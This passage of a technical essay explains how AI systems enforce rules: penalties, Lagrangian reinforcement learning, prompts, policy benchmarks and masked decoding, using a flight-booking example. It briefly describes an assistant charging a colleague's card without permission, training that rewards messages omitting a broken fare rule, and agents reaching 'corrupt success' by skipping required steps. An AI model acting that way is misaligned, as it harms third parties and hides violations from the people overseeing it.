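- Remove a variable, for example by no longer trying to book a hotel with the flight.
- Remove a constraint, for example by ignoring the arrival time.

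The methods symbolic systems use when the rules cannot all be met are all ways of loosening constraints, since removing a constraint is the same as loosening it until it permits everything. XCON enlarged a domain, the set of permitted options, when it added a box to an order whose circuit boards did not fit.

The outcome can depend on how distance is measured. One measure is the number of solutions that a change adds. In the example, dropping either rule adds one flight. If another eleven cheap flights landed after 10:00, dropping the arrival rule would add twelve solutions and dropping the fare rule would add only one. The program would drop the fare rule and book A merely because the timetable contains many cheap late flights.

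A small wardrobe problem from Barták shows how this method differs from ranking. A person must combine a shirt, shoes and trousers. Three constraints list the pairs that match, and no outfit satisfies all three. Permitting one extra pair makes the problem solvable, and five outfits are then equally good. Elsewhere, the *Guide to Constraint Programming* ranks the same constraints. Shirt and trousers must match, shoes and trousers should match, and the match between shirt and shoes matters least. This ranking leaves only two of the five outfits.

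### When a penalty reproduces a hard limit

A penalty of the right shape and size gives exactly the same answer as a hard limit whenever some option meets the limit. For example, let x be a continuous quantity, the number of euros to spend on a trip. The ideal amount is 340, so the goal is to minimize (x − 340)². With a hard limit of 300, the best choice is 300.

Now replace the limit with a quadratic penalty of weight m. Above 300, the program minimises

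(x − 340)² + m(x − 300)².

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so 2(x − 340) + 2m(x − 300) = 0. If e is the excess x − 300, this becomes e − 40 + me = 0, so e = 40/(1 + m). The excess shrinks as m grows, but no finite m removes it.

With a linear penalty of weight k, the program minimises (x − 340)² + k(x − 300) when x is above 300. The derivative is zero when 2(x − 340) + k = 0, so the excess over 300 is e = 40 − k/2, which reaches zero at k = 80. For any larger k the answer stays at 300, since spending less would move x further from 340.

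| Weight (m or k) | Excess with a quadratic penalty | Excess with a linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 euros | 39.50 euros |
| 9 | 4 euros | 35.50 euros |
| 39 | 1 euro | 20.50 euros |
| 80 | 0.49 euros | 0 |
| 399 | 0.10 euros | 0 |

The slopes at the limit explain the difference. At 300 euros, spending slightly more lowers the original cost by 80 points per euro. The quadratic penalty has a slope of zero there, so a small enough excess always lowers the total. The linear penalty adds k points per euro from the first cent over the limit. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves a version of the quadratic result for a controller's inputs, in which half of the excess remains at a weight of 1, as in the first row of the table.

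Mathematicians call the figure of 80 the constraint's multiplier. They call a penalty exact if it gives the same solution as the hard constraint. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the problem with hard limits has a solution, and the weight on each limit is greater than its multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution and no violations.

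But the multiplier depends on the case. If the ideal amount rises from 340 to 500 euros, the slope at the limit becomes 400, and a weight of 100, which was enough before, leaves an excess of 200 − 50 = 150 euros. Even an exact penalty is therefore soft enforcement, because the limit could hold on every ordinary trip a developer tests and the program could still spend 450 euros on an unusual one. The theorem also assumes that the program solves the minimization again for each case, which a neural network trained with a penalty does not do.

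### Softened limits in control

Exact penalties matter in practice to engineers who control machines. In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a model of a machine or plant to predict its behaviour over the next few steps. It calculates the inputs that minimise an objective function while keeping the predictions within limits, applies the first input, then repeats the process with new measurements.

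For example, a tank might have to stay at or below 80 degrees. If a disturbance heats it to 82 and full cooling lowers the temperature by one degree per step, no input can bring the next reading down to 80. With a hard limit, the problem is infeasible, and the controller has no command to send when the tank most needs cooling. If the limit is replaced by a penalty on every degree above 80, the plan with the lowest penalty is full cooling, which gives 81 degrees and then 80.

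Besides disturbances, *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) lists inaccurate models and wrong estimates of the plant's current state as causes of infeasibility. A controller with only hard limits then needs a backup controller. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied exact penalties to such controllers. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (2024) cites their work for a penalty that ideally gives the same solution as hard limits whenever those limits can all be met. The weights are harder to choose than in the trip example because the controller solves a new problem at every step, and each weight has to exceed its multiplier in all of them.

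Engineers keep some constraints hard even when they soften others. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) keeps a hard limit on the input that the controller is about to apply, because a valve or motor can't exceed its physical maximum. Morton and colleagues keep a robot's equations of motion hard, because a plan whose forces don't match its accelerations describes a movement that can't happen. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) combines soft and hard limits for a chemical process, with a penalty on product concentrations above 2.4 moles per litre and a hard limit a fixed amount higher. According to the paper, penalties on predicted values don't guarantee that the real plant, with its disturbances, will stay within the limits.

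If limits do conflict, the shape of the penalty determines which ones are violated. If two limits are 10 units apart, their violations must add up to 10. With linear weights of 2 and 1, minimizing the total penalty puts all 10 units on the limit with weight 1, much as a ranking would. Quadratic penalties with the same weights put about 3.3 units on the first limit and 6.7 on the second. Morton and colleagues prefer linear penalties for robots because quadratic ones also spread small violations to limits that were never in conflict. The solver must also be fast, because a robot may have hundreds of limits and need a new command every millisecond. The team reports that its solver handles infeasible problems up to 40 times faster than the best alternatives.

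### Who sets the weights

Morton and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it. The robot can't both stay inside its workspace and avoid the obstacle. If the workspace boundary has the larger weight, the robot stays inside and collides with the obstacle. If the obstacle has the larger weight, the robot crosses the boundary. When the obstacle is a person, whoever set the weights has decided whether the robot collides with that person.

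*On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* says that engineers usually find the necessary degree of softening by trial and error, and analyses how softening affects a controller's stability. Stability is a good reason to prefer one setting to another, but it doesn't show that the people affected would accept the trade-off.

Choosing the travel assistant's weights involves a similar decision. At one point per minute, an hour of the traveller's time is worth 60 euros, and at half a point it is worth 30. A programmer who picks a round number sets that value without asking the traveller. Someone with a job interview at 10:30 would gladly pay the extra 40 euros for A, while someone on a weekend visit might prefer B. When there is time, the assistant can show the traveller both flights.

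The traveller's consent isn't enough when the violation harms somebody else. Suppose a third rule forbids charging a card without its owner's permission, with a penalty of 50 points. The assistant finds a flight that meets R1 and R2 but can only be booked on a colleague's card. At one point per euro and per minute, A's penalty is 40 points, so the assistant doesn't charge the card. If A's fare then rises to 360 euros, A and B both have penalties of 60 points, and the assistant charges the colleague. Raising the third rule's penalty to 1,000 points would make this rarer, but the assistant would still do it if the other fares were high enough. The colleague bears the harm, gains nothing from the trip and had no say in the weights.

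A rule that should hold whatever the gain from breaking it belongs at the required level, where the program removes any option that violates it before comparing the rest. In their job-recommendation example, Hosobe and Satoh treat the rule that reserves one dataset for analysis this way, so no gain in performance can justify using that dataset for recommendations.

However, any required rule can make the problem infeasible again. This is tolerable for the travel assistant, because it can always satisfy the permission rule by booking nothing. The cornered robot has no such option, since standing still may also end in a collision. If its designers made the rules against hitting the wall and the obstacle both absolute, the solver would return no command and the robot's momentum would determine where it went. Designers can safely make a rule absolute where some permitted action will always remain.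 Where that isn't guaranteed, they have to rank even their most serious rules in advance, or restrict the machine's speed and surroundings so that it can always stop in time.

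## Neural systems that treat rules as tendencies

A constraint solver applies the rules to each new case, whereas a neural network works from weights fixed during training. Without a mask or a checker, a rule can influence the network's result only by shaping the weights during training or by being part of the text that the network reads.

Developers commonly shape the weights by adding a penalty to the training loss (the number that training reduces), lowering a learning agent's reward for each violation, or training the network on people's preferences between answers. They can also write the rule in the prompt, the instructions that a language model receives. Each method can move probability from flights A and B to flights C and D, but none removes A and B from the options.

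### A penalty on illegal outputs

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a penalty that depends only on how much probability a network gives to outputs that meet the rule. In the flight example, the reasoning runs like this:

1. In ordinary training, each example has one right answer. If the network gives it probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.
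2. A rule allows a set of answers, here C and D. The probability that a random pick falls in the set is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.
3. Putting this total into the usual formula gives a semantic loss of −ln 0.20 = 1.61.

Many networks give a separate probability to each of several yes-or-no labels. The semantic loss then multiplies the label probabilities within each legal combination x and adds up the products:

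L = −ln Σ (over legal x) [ Π pᵢ (labels true in x) × Π (1 − pᵢ) (labels false in x) ]

Suppose a network classifying a traffic light assigns "red" a probability of 0.7 and "green" 0.6, and a rule forbids the two together. The forbidden combination has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.58 and the loss is 0.54.

Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no other function meets a short list of requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss, and a rule about a single label must give the usual training loss. Two wordings of the same rule therefore always have the same loss. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic, lack this property. One version scores "not red" at 0.3 in the example and the equivalent "not red or not red" at 0.51.

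The semantic loss doesn't distinguish good legal flights from bad ones, so developers multiply it by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss for the task. Violations can persist because the semantic loss lowers the scores of illegal flights less strongly as their probabilities fall. Its derivative with respect to a flight's score is p for an illegal flight and p − p/0.20 for a legal one, where p is the flight's probability and 0.20 is the total probability of the legal flights. This gives 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B, −0.60 for C and −0.20 for D, so training lowers the first two scores and raises the others. Once A and B together hold only 1% of the probability, their derivatives add up to 0.01, an eightieth of the original 0.80. If many customers in the training data bought flights like A, the task loss works to raise the scores of those flights, and training can end with some probability still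 on illegal flights.

### What training penalties have achieved

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on problems that a small network could not learn from the data alone. In one, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. The plain network got 86% of the individual edges right, but only 7% of its outputs formed a path between the two points. Semantic loss raised that share to 70% and the share of completely correct answers from 6% to 29%, while accuracy on individual edges fell slightly.

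Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, repeated the comparison on 18 tasks with newer networks. The results varied enormously.

| Task | Experiment | Legal outputs without penalty | Legal outputs with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths on a grid | Xu and colleagues | 7% | 70% |
| Ranking four kinds of sushi | Xu and colleagues | 3% | 55% |
| Sushi rankings | Bortolotti and colleagues | 6% | 88% |
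| Driving scenes | Bortolotti and colleagues | 65% | 81% |
| Sudoku | Bortolotti and colleagues | 11% | 23% |

On Sudoku, the penalty clearly improved the predicted labels, but 77% of the outputs still broke a rule, because one wrong digit makes the whole grid illegal. A hard output layer built from the same formulas produced only legal outputs on every task in the table.

The driving task is adapted from an older dataset, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which made the problem widely known. *ROAD-R* uses 22 videos recorded from a car, in which people had marked each road user and traffic light and described it with some of 41 labels. It adds 243 rules that every one of those descriptions satisfies, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". The rules allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. Six leading video networks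 were trained on these descriptions, which contained no violations, but more than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule. By one standard measure, the most accurate of the six broke rules more often than the least accurate.

Most predictions broke about two rules, so a typical one kept 241 of the 243, or 99.2%. Some violations may have been omissions, since a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two rules, one requiring a road user or traffic light and one requiring a location. However, all six networks did produce the red-and-green contradiction.

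Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained the networks with fuzzy-logic penalties at three weights. Accuracy usually improved, but the number of predictions that broke a rule did not fall significantly. The 2026 adaptation did reduce violations, from 35% to 19% of predictions. Its task and networks differ from those of 2022, so the difference between over 90% in 2022 and 19% in 2026 doesn't measure progress.

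### A price that rises with violations

Somebody has to choose the weight of a training penalty. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a Lagrangian method adjusts the weight automatically. The developers define a cost for breaking the rule and a budget for the average cost. The training program then alternates between improving the agent and updating a multiplier λ:

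new λ = λ + α(g − ε)

Here g is the measured cost, ε is the budget and α sets the size of each step. The program keeps λ between zero and a maximum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier λ as a learned penalty for violation. The agent judges an action by its reward advantage (how much more reward it brings than usual) minus λ times its cost advantage. If booking flight A brings 5 points more reward than usual and 1 point more cost, training encourages it at λ = 2 (5 − 2 = 3) and discourages it at λ = 6 (5 − 6 = −1).

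The penalty weight λ lags behind the agent's behaviour. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets both the step size and the violation budget to 0.01. With these values, an agent that breaks the rule on 80% of trips raises λ by 0.0079 per update, so λ needs about 127 updates to rise by 1. If the agent then stops breaking the rule, λ falls by only 0.0001 per update. The agent may stay overcautious for a long time, until λ has dropped far enough for violations to return and the cycle to start again.

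*Learning When to Act* compares this method with a hard override for controllers that also choose how long to wait between corrections. On a simulated pendulum, the best saved version of the Lagrangian controller had a violation rate of 8%. The final version averaged 43%, but training runs varied so much that some must have violated the limit almost always and others hardly ever. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the rates were 35% and 59%. The override kept violations at zero on both tasks by construction. On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best Lagrangian controller had almost no violations, but it did this by waiting half as long between corrections.

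Engineers have used faster-reacting controllers to reduce the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that one such controller reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them. The violation rate fell from 90% to 50% on one simulated car task and from 47% to 21% on another.

Even a perfectly tuned multiplier permits violations up to the budget, which applies only to the average. An assistant could break R1 on every Christmas booking and stay under 1% if it never broke the rule otherwise. A separate multiplier for every situation would prevent this in principle, but there are too many situations to list, so a second network has to estimate the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard training makes such networks oscillate severely. It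 addresses this by combining the multiplier with a quadratic penalty.

### Preferences and prompts

Unlike semantic loss and Lagrangian costs, preference training doesn't need a rule that a program can test during training. Human raters, or another model, compare two answers to the same request, and the developers fit a score r to their choices. A common model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer C to answer A at 1/(1 + e^(−(r_C − r_A))). If raters choose a legal flight over an illegal one 95% of the time, the legal flight's score is higher by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

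Developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its original probabilities. If they give the two aims equal weight, the best solution multiplies the probability of A and B by e^(−2.94) relative to C and D. The illegal flights then have a probability of about 17%, almost the same as with the penalty of w = 3 in the opening example.

The method also depends on what the raters can see. A rater who reads "Your flight is booked and lands at 09:00" has no reason to mark it down if the message omits the fare, so training would reward the violation.

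An operator can state a rule in a prompt without training the network. For example, the operator writes "The fare must be at most 300 euros" above the traveller's request, and the network processes that sentence with the same arithmetic as the rest of the text.

How well this works depends on the rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one instruction at a time. The model always avoided commas when told to, but it met an exact character count only 62% of the time. It can avoid commas by making the same simple choice at each step, but to meet a character count it has to keep track of the whole answer.

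Models also tend to follow an instruction less reliably the further back it appeared. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews experiments in which compliance with one constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns of a conversation, and compliance with several at once fell by more than 38%. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored joint compliance to between 90% and 100%. A travel company could do this at little cost.

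### Many rules at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested how well models follow the rules in a prompt as the number of rules grows. She asked 15 models to write short texts that followed one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types, such as "exactly three paragraphs" or "include the word solar". A compatibility test first removed combinations that no text could satisfy, and programs checked every answer.

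The models followed a single rule about 71% of the time. Each extra rule reduced the average success rate per rule by roughly 8% of its previous value. The share of answers that met every rule fell much faster. With eight rules, the models met any given rule 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, met every rule in more than half of its answers until the number of rules reached seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

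Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, since the average correlation between pairs of rules was 0.067. The pooled figures alone would suggest otherwise, because eight independent rules, each with a 41% success rate, would all hold less than 0.1% of the time, far below the pooled 5.7%. The gap probably arises because pooling mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. If one model in 15 met all eight rules half the time and the others never did, the pooled rate would still be 3.3%.

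The test also allows a fair comparison between generations, because every model faced the same kinds of rules.

| Model | Answers that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 68% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 50% |

Violations have therefore fallen by more than half within OpenAI's series and by about two fifths within Anthropic's, although the Anthropic comparison starts with a model from a smaller product line. These averages cover sets of one to twelve rules, many of them artificial. They don't measure how often the same models would break R1, because a simple price limit is much easier to keep than a palindromic sentence structure.

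Tests with larger numbers of simple rules show a different pattern. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords. As the number of keywords grew, the best models' compliance held steady up to a point and then fell sharply. An operator who adds rules one by one to a working prompt may therefore get no warning before compliance drops.

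Vasileva also included 444 prompts with rules that contradicted each other, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". A constraint solver would report the conflict or apply weights that somebody had chosen. The models included the required word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the ban on the letter. All 15 models showed the same order of priority, which no operator had set.

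### Small violation rates over many steps

An agent that books a trip may search, compare, reserve, pay and send confirmations, and it can break a rule at any step. If the steps are independent, their semantic losses add up. A step with a 99% probability of obeying the rules has a loss of about 0.01. Fifty such steps have a total loss of about 0.50, and e^(−0.50) is about 0.61, so the agent completes the task without a violation about 61% of the time.

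| Violation rate per step | Loss per step | Tasks without a violation, 10 steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 90% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

Real steps are seldom independent. If an agent violates a rule in 1% of steps on average, the violations could all fall in the same 1% of tasks, or they could be spread out so that half of all 50-step tasks contain exactly one. A developer who wants to know how many customers the agent will affect therefore has to measure the share of whole tasks that contain a violation.

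### Violations that nobody sees

The neural assistant's booking of flight A was a silent violation, because the request had the same form as a legal one and nothing in the system checked whether the fare rule held. The network's probability of 0.50 for flight A can't be used to detect the violation, because it measures how likely the assistant is to pick that flight, not how likely the flight is to be legal.

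A chess program checks each move against the position and the rules and refuses illegal ones, so a language model that keeps proposing illegal moves may lose the game. The model's tendency to break rules could be the same in an environment that doesn't test moves and report the result, but its violations could then go unnoticed.

Even a careful check of the outcome can miss a broken rule. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, gives the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. If the customer did want the return, the final database is correct, and only the conversation shows that the agent skipped a required step. Skipping that step with another customer could result in an unwanted return.

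### Agents that work from a written policy

Customer-service benchmarks test agents on rules closer to those that companies use. In the tau-bench family, the agent receives a policy in ordinary language and a set of tools, and a second language model plays the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the newer version, tau²-bench, which covers an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Some tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request and others require it to carry the request out correctly, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. The benchmark counts a success only if the final database is correct and the agent meets further conditions stated in words.

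Models choose tokens partly at random, so researchers repeat each task. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and pass^4 is the chance that all four do. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, independently of earlier attempts, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. Pass^4 is more useful to a company whose agent gets one attempt per customer, because that company should care about consistency.

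*SOPBench* (2025) tests whether agents follow the order of a procedure as well as its conditions. It has 663 cases in five domains, compared with 165 in two for the original tau-bench. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examines tau-bench runs for what it calls corrupt success, where an agent reaches the right result by breaking the procedure. It scores what the agent did separately from what the agent told the customer about the policy, so it catches an agent that quotes the cancellation rule correctly and then makes a cancellation the rule forbids. The parts of the evaluation that need judgment rely on another language model, which can also make mistakes.

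An agent can fail a benchmark task without violating the policy. It may have chosen the wrong item while following every rule, or the benchmark itself may be wrong. *PolicyBank* (2026) reports that audits of tau-bench found answer keys that contradict the written policy. It also examines tasks that four leading models consistently failed and identifies cases where the policy had a gap, so the agent had no relevant rule to misread. A rise in benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect corrected answer keys, and the failure rate does not measure the share of customers whose policy rights the agent violates.

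### Where a tendency is the better tool

The most important advantage of soft enforcement is that it can handle norms nobody knows how to write as a test. "Be considerate to travellers who have just missed a connection" is a useful instruction to a language model. A programmer who tried to formalise it would end up with a list of banned phrases, and an agent could avoid them all and still be unkind.

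Other norms are easy to write but have exceptions. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. If a car's perception system enforced this as a hard rule, it could not correctly describe someone crossing elsewhere, which is when a correct description matters most. A network can learn that most pedestrians use crossings and still recognise one who doesn't.

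Training penalties can also partly make up for missing data. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on a fifth of the labelled ROAD-R data and raised its average precision from 26.8% to 30.8% by adding the rules as a penalty. With all the data, the same penalty made the result slightly worse, and another version improved it by one point. In *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which used a larger driving dataset, the rules made training about 2.75 times slower, but a network trained with a penalty needs no checker when it runs.

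A mistaken rule may do less damage as a penalty than as a hard constraint. In one test, Bortolotti and colleagues used a formula written by a language model that allowed only 2% of the valid outputs. In the hard layer, it lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by 0.11 compared with the correct formula. As a penalty, it lowered the score by only 0.05 compared with no penalty, because the training examples still pulled the network towards the right answers. However, the penalty also made valid outputs less common.

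Soft systems often break a rule by only a small amount. If the instruction asks for 50 words, a text of 48 is still usable and more helpful than no text. Small errors are not acceptable in a payment's account number, where one wrong digit is as bad as ten.

Operators also benefit from each better model without rewriting their rules, as the fall from 81% to 36% in Vasileva's test shows. They may use that gain to run longer tasks. If steps are independent, an agent that must complete 95% of its 1,000-step tasks without a violation can break a rule in only about one step in 20,000. Checking that rate requires tens of thousands of observed steps and a way to detect violations.

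## Building the rule into what the generator can output

Training penalties, preferences and prompts all leave some probability that the generator will choose flight A or B. If the system deletes both flights before the generator chooses, the chance of a violation is zero, even over a thousand steps. Engineers can delete illegal actions from a menu, block illegal tokens while a language model writes, or give a network a final layer that can output only legal answers.

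### Masks over actions

A reinforcement learning agent with a fixed set of actions gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For the four flights, scores of −0.69, −1.20, −1.90 and −3.00 produce the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

A mask changes the scores before they are converted to probabilities. A small program tests each flight against R1 and R2 and replaces the scores of A and B, which fail, with minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so all the probability is divided between C and D. *Reinforcement Learning control strategies for Electric Vehicles and Renewable energy sources* (2024) describes the same replacement and says that the agent trains more slowly with the usual alternative, a negative reward for each illegal choice.

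An agent that learns from penalties has to try illegal actions to find out they are bad. If 990 of 1,000 actions are illegal and a task takes ten legal steps in a row, an untrained agent picking at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) found that penalised agents sometimes struggled to earn even their first reward, while masking kept working as the number of illegal actions grew. The paper also shows that the usual training calculation remains valid with masking.

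A network trained with a mask doesn't learn that flight A is illegal. The mask blocks A whatever its score, so training never corrects that score. The 2020 paper reports that its agents still behaved usefully after the researchers removed the mask. But an agent can behave usefully and still break rules, so enforcement is hard only while the mask is in place.

### Masks over words

A language model has no fixed menu of complete answers, so engineers describe the legal ones with a grammar, a set of rules for building well-formed text. A common target is JSON, a format of named fields that programs use to exchange data. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the procedure, known as constrained decoding:

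1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. A program called an incremental parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next.
3. The decoder, the program that picks tokens, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest.
4. It picks a token, appends it and starts again.

The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI did not give their customers in 2023. OpenAI now offers the masking as a built-in service.

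A mask constrains only the text a model writes, so the output can obey a rule and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a booking request has a fare field, and the grammar allows only three-digit numbers up to 300. The model has picked flight A, which costs 340 euros, and starts to write "340". After the "3", the grammar allows only zeros, so the request gives the fare as 300 euros. The field satisfies R1, but the traveller still pays too much. To enforce R1 on the purchase, the engineer has to look up the fares first and mask the field that names the flight, so that the model can write only "C" or "D".

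Tokens also don't always line up with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and the comma after it, and a decoder that accepts only one symbol at a time would make the model split the text into unusual tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy and presented an algorithm that enforces the grammar while interfering with the model as little as possible.

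### How step-by-step masks distort the odds

Ideally, a constraint would remove illegal texts without changing the relative odds of the legal ones. If the model gives one legal text twice the probability of another, the constrained system should produce it twice as often. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as a formal goal, but masking one token at a time doesn't achieve it.

Suppose a text can begin with X, which has a probability of 0.9, or Y, which has a probability of 0.1. The legal continuations have a total probability of 0.01 after X and 0.9 after Y.

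| First token | Probability | Legal continuations | Legal texts, as a share of all texts | Share with a mask | Share of all legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Y | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 91% |

The mask allows both first tokens because each can still lead to a legal text, so the decoder picks X 90% of the time. After X, it must choose from the 1% of continuations that are legal. If the model instead wrote freely and a filter discarded the illegal texts, only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or about 9%, of the remaining texts would begin with X.

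Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open language model. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

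*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that gives every string equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should make up one in 17 outputs on average, but with a mask it makes up half of them.

### Restoring the odds

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes complete texts without a mask and a program discards the illegal ones. The remaining texts occur with exactly the right odds. In the example, 9.9% of texts are legal, so the model needs about ten attempts for each legal text. If only one text in a million were legal, it would need about a million attempts.

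Park and colleagues looked for a way to get the same odds while writing from left to right. The correct weight for a token is its probability multiplied by c, the chance that the model would finish legally after that token without a mask. An ordinary mask treats c as 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier attempts. If the illegal continuations in the X and Y example all show up at the second token, ASAp works like this:

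1. It starts with c = 1 for both tokens and picks X with a probability of 0.9.
2. While it completes the text, it masks tokens that hold 99% of the probability. It records this and lowers c for X to 0.01.
3. On the next attempt, X has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and Y has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the probability of X drops to about 8%.
4. Once an attempt has begun with Y, c for Y falls to 0.9, and X reaches its correct share of 9%.

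The estimates improve slowly when a violation lies many tokens ahead, as it can in real texts. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct answers and the ordinary mask produced 12. On another, ASAp was still far from the right odds and produced 69, while the mask produced 363. Restoring the model's odds also helps only if the model tends to prefer correct answers. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls ASAp impractical because it can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge.

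*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies rejection to single tokens. The decoder draws a token, tests it and, if it is illegal, removes it from the list and draws again. Each token has the same chance of being chosen as under an ordinary mask, but the decoder typically tests two or three tokens per step, while a full mask may require testing more than 100,000. On a pattern-matching task, the method was about 50 times faster.

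The rejections also help correct the distortion, because many rejections suggest that few continuations are legal at that point in the text. To measure this, the decoder keeps drawing until it has accepted a legal token twice. It then estimates the total probability of the legal tokens as (1 − ψ)/(n + 1), where ψ is the probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance and n is the total number of rejections. With the four flights, it might reject A, accept C, reject B and accept C again. The estimate is then (1 − 0.50)/3 = 0.17. The true value is 0.20, which is also the average of the estimate over all possible runs.

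The system writes several drafts in parallel and weights each one by these estimates. Out of ten drafts, nine might begin with X and one with Y. At the second token, each X draft gets a weight of about 0.01 and the Y draft about 0.9. The Y draft then holds 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.09), or 91%, of the total weight, which is the correct share. The system copies drafts with large weights and drops those with small ones.

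| Task | No constraint | Step-by-step constraint | Five weighted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53% | 57% | 61% |
| JSON documents | 68% | 78% | 90% |
| Formal planning goals | 3% | 18% | 53% |
| Text patterns | 57% | 99% | 99% |

The table gives the accuracy Lipkin and colleagues measured with small open models. Weighting helped most where the test on unfinished text could miss violations. For text patterns, the test allowed a token only if the text could still be finished without breaking the pattern, so weighting had little to improve. Generating the weighted drafts took two to five times as long as generating a single constrained text.

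*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete texts, so that the model itself can learn to avoid openings such as X.

### Layers that cover the whole output

Some networks produce all parts of an answer at once, and a final layer can then apply the rule to the complete answer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, designed a layer that spreads probability over the legal combinations only. The traffic light from the discussion of semantic loss had a probability of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green. If the two labels are independent, the combinations are as follows:

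| Combination | Original probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.42 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Green only | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The layer deletes the first row and divides the others by their total of 0.58. It does this for every answer, whereas semantic loss uses the total only as a penalty during training. Because the layer rescales complete combinations, it avoids the distortion that step-by-step masks cause. Ahmed and colleagues' layer can also represent labels that depend on each other. They report that it was more accurate than competing methods at finding paths, ranking preferences and assigning nested categories, and that it never broke a constraint.

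The total is hard to compute because a rule can allow so many combinations. The driving rules in *ROAD-R* allow about 5 million, too many to add up one by one for every video frame. Layers of this kind therefore rely on a compact form of the rule, in which combinations share parts of the calculation, but some rules have no compact form. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) criticises another layer, MultiplexNet, for needing the rule as a list of alternatives, which is often too long to handle.

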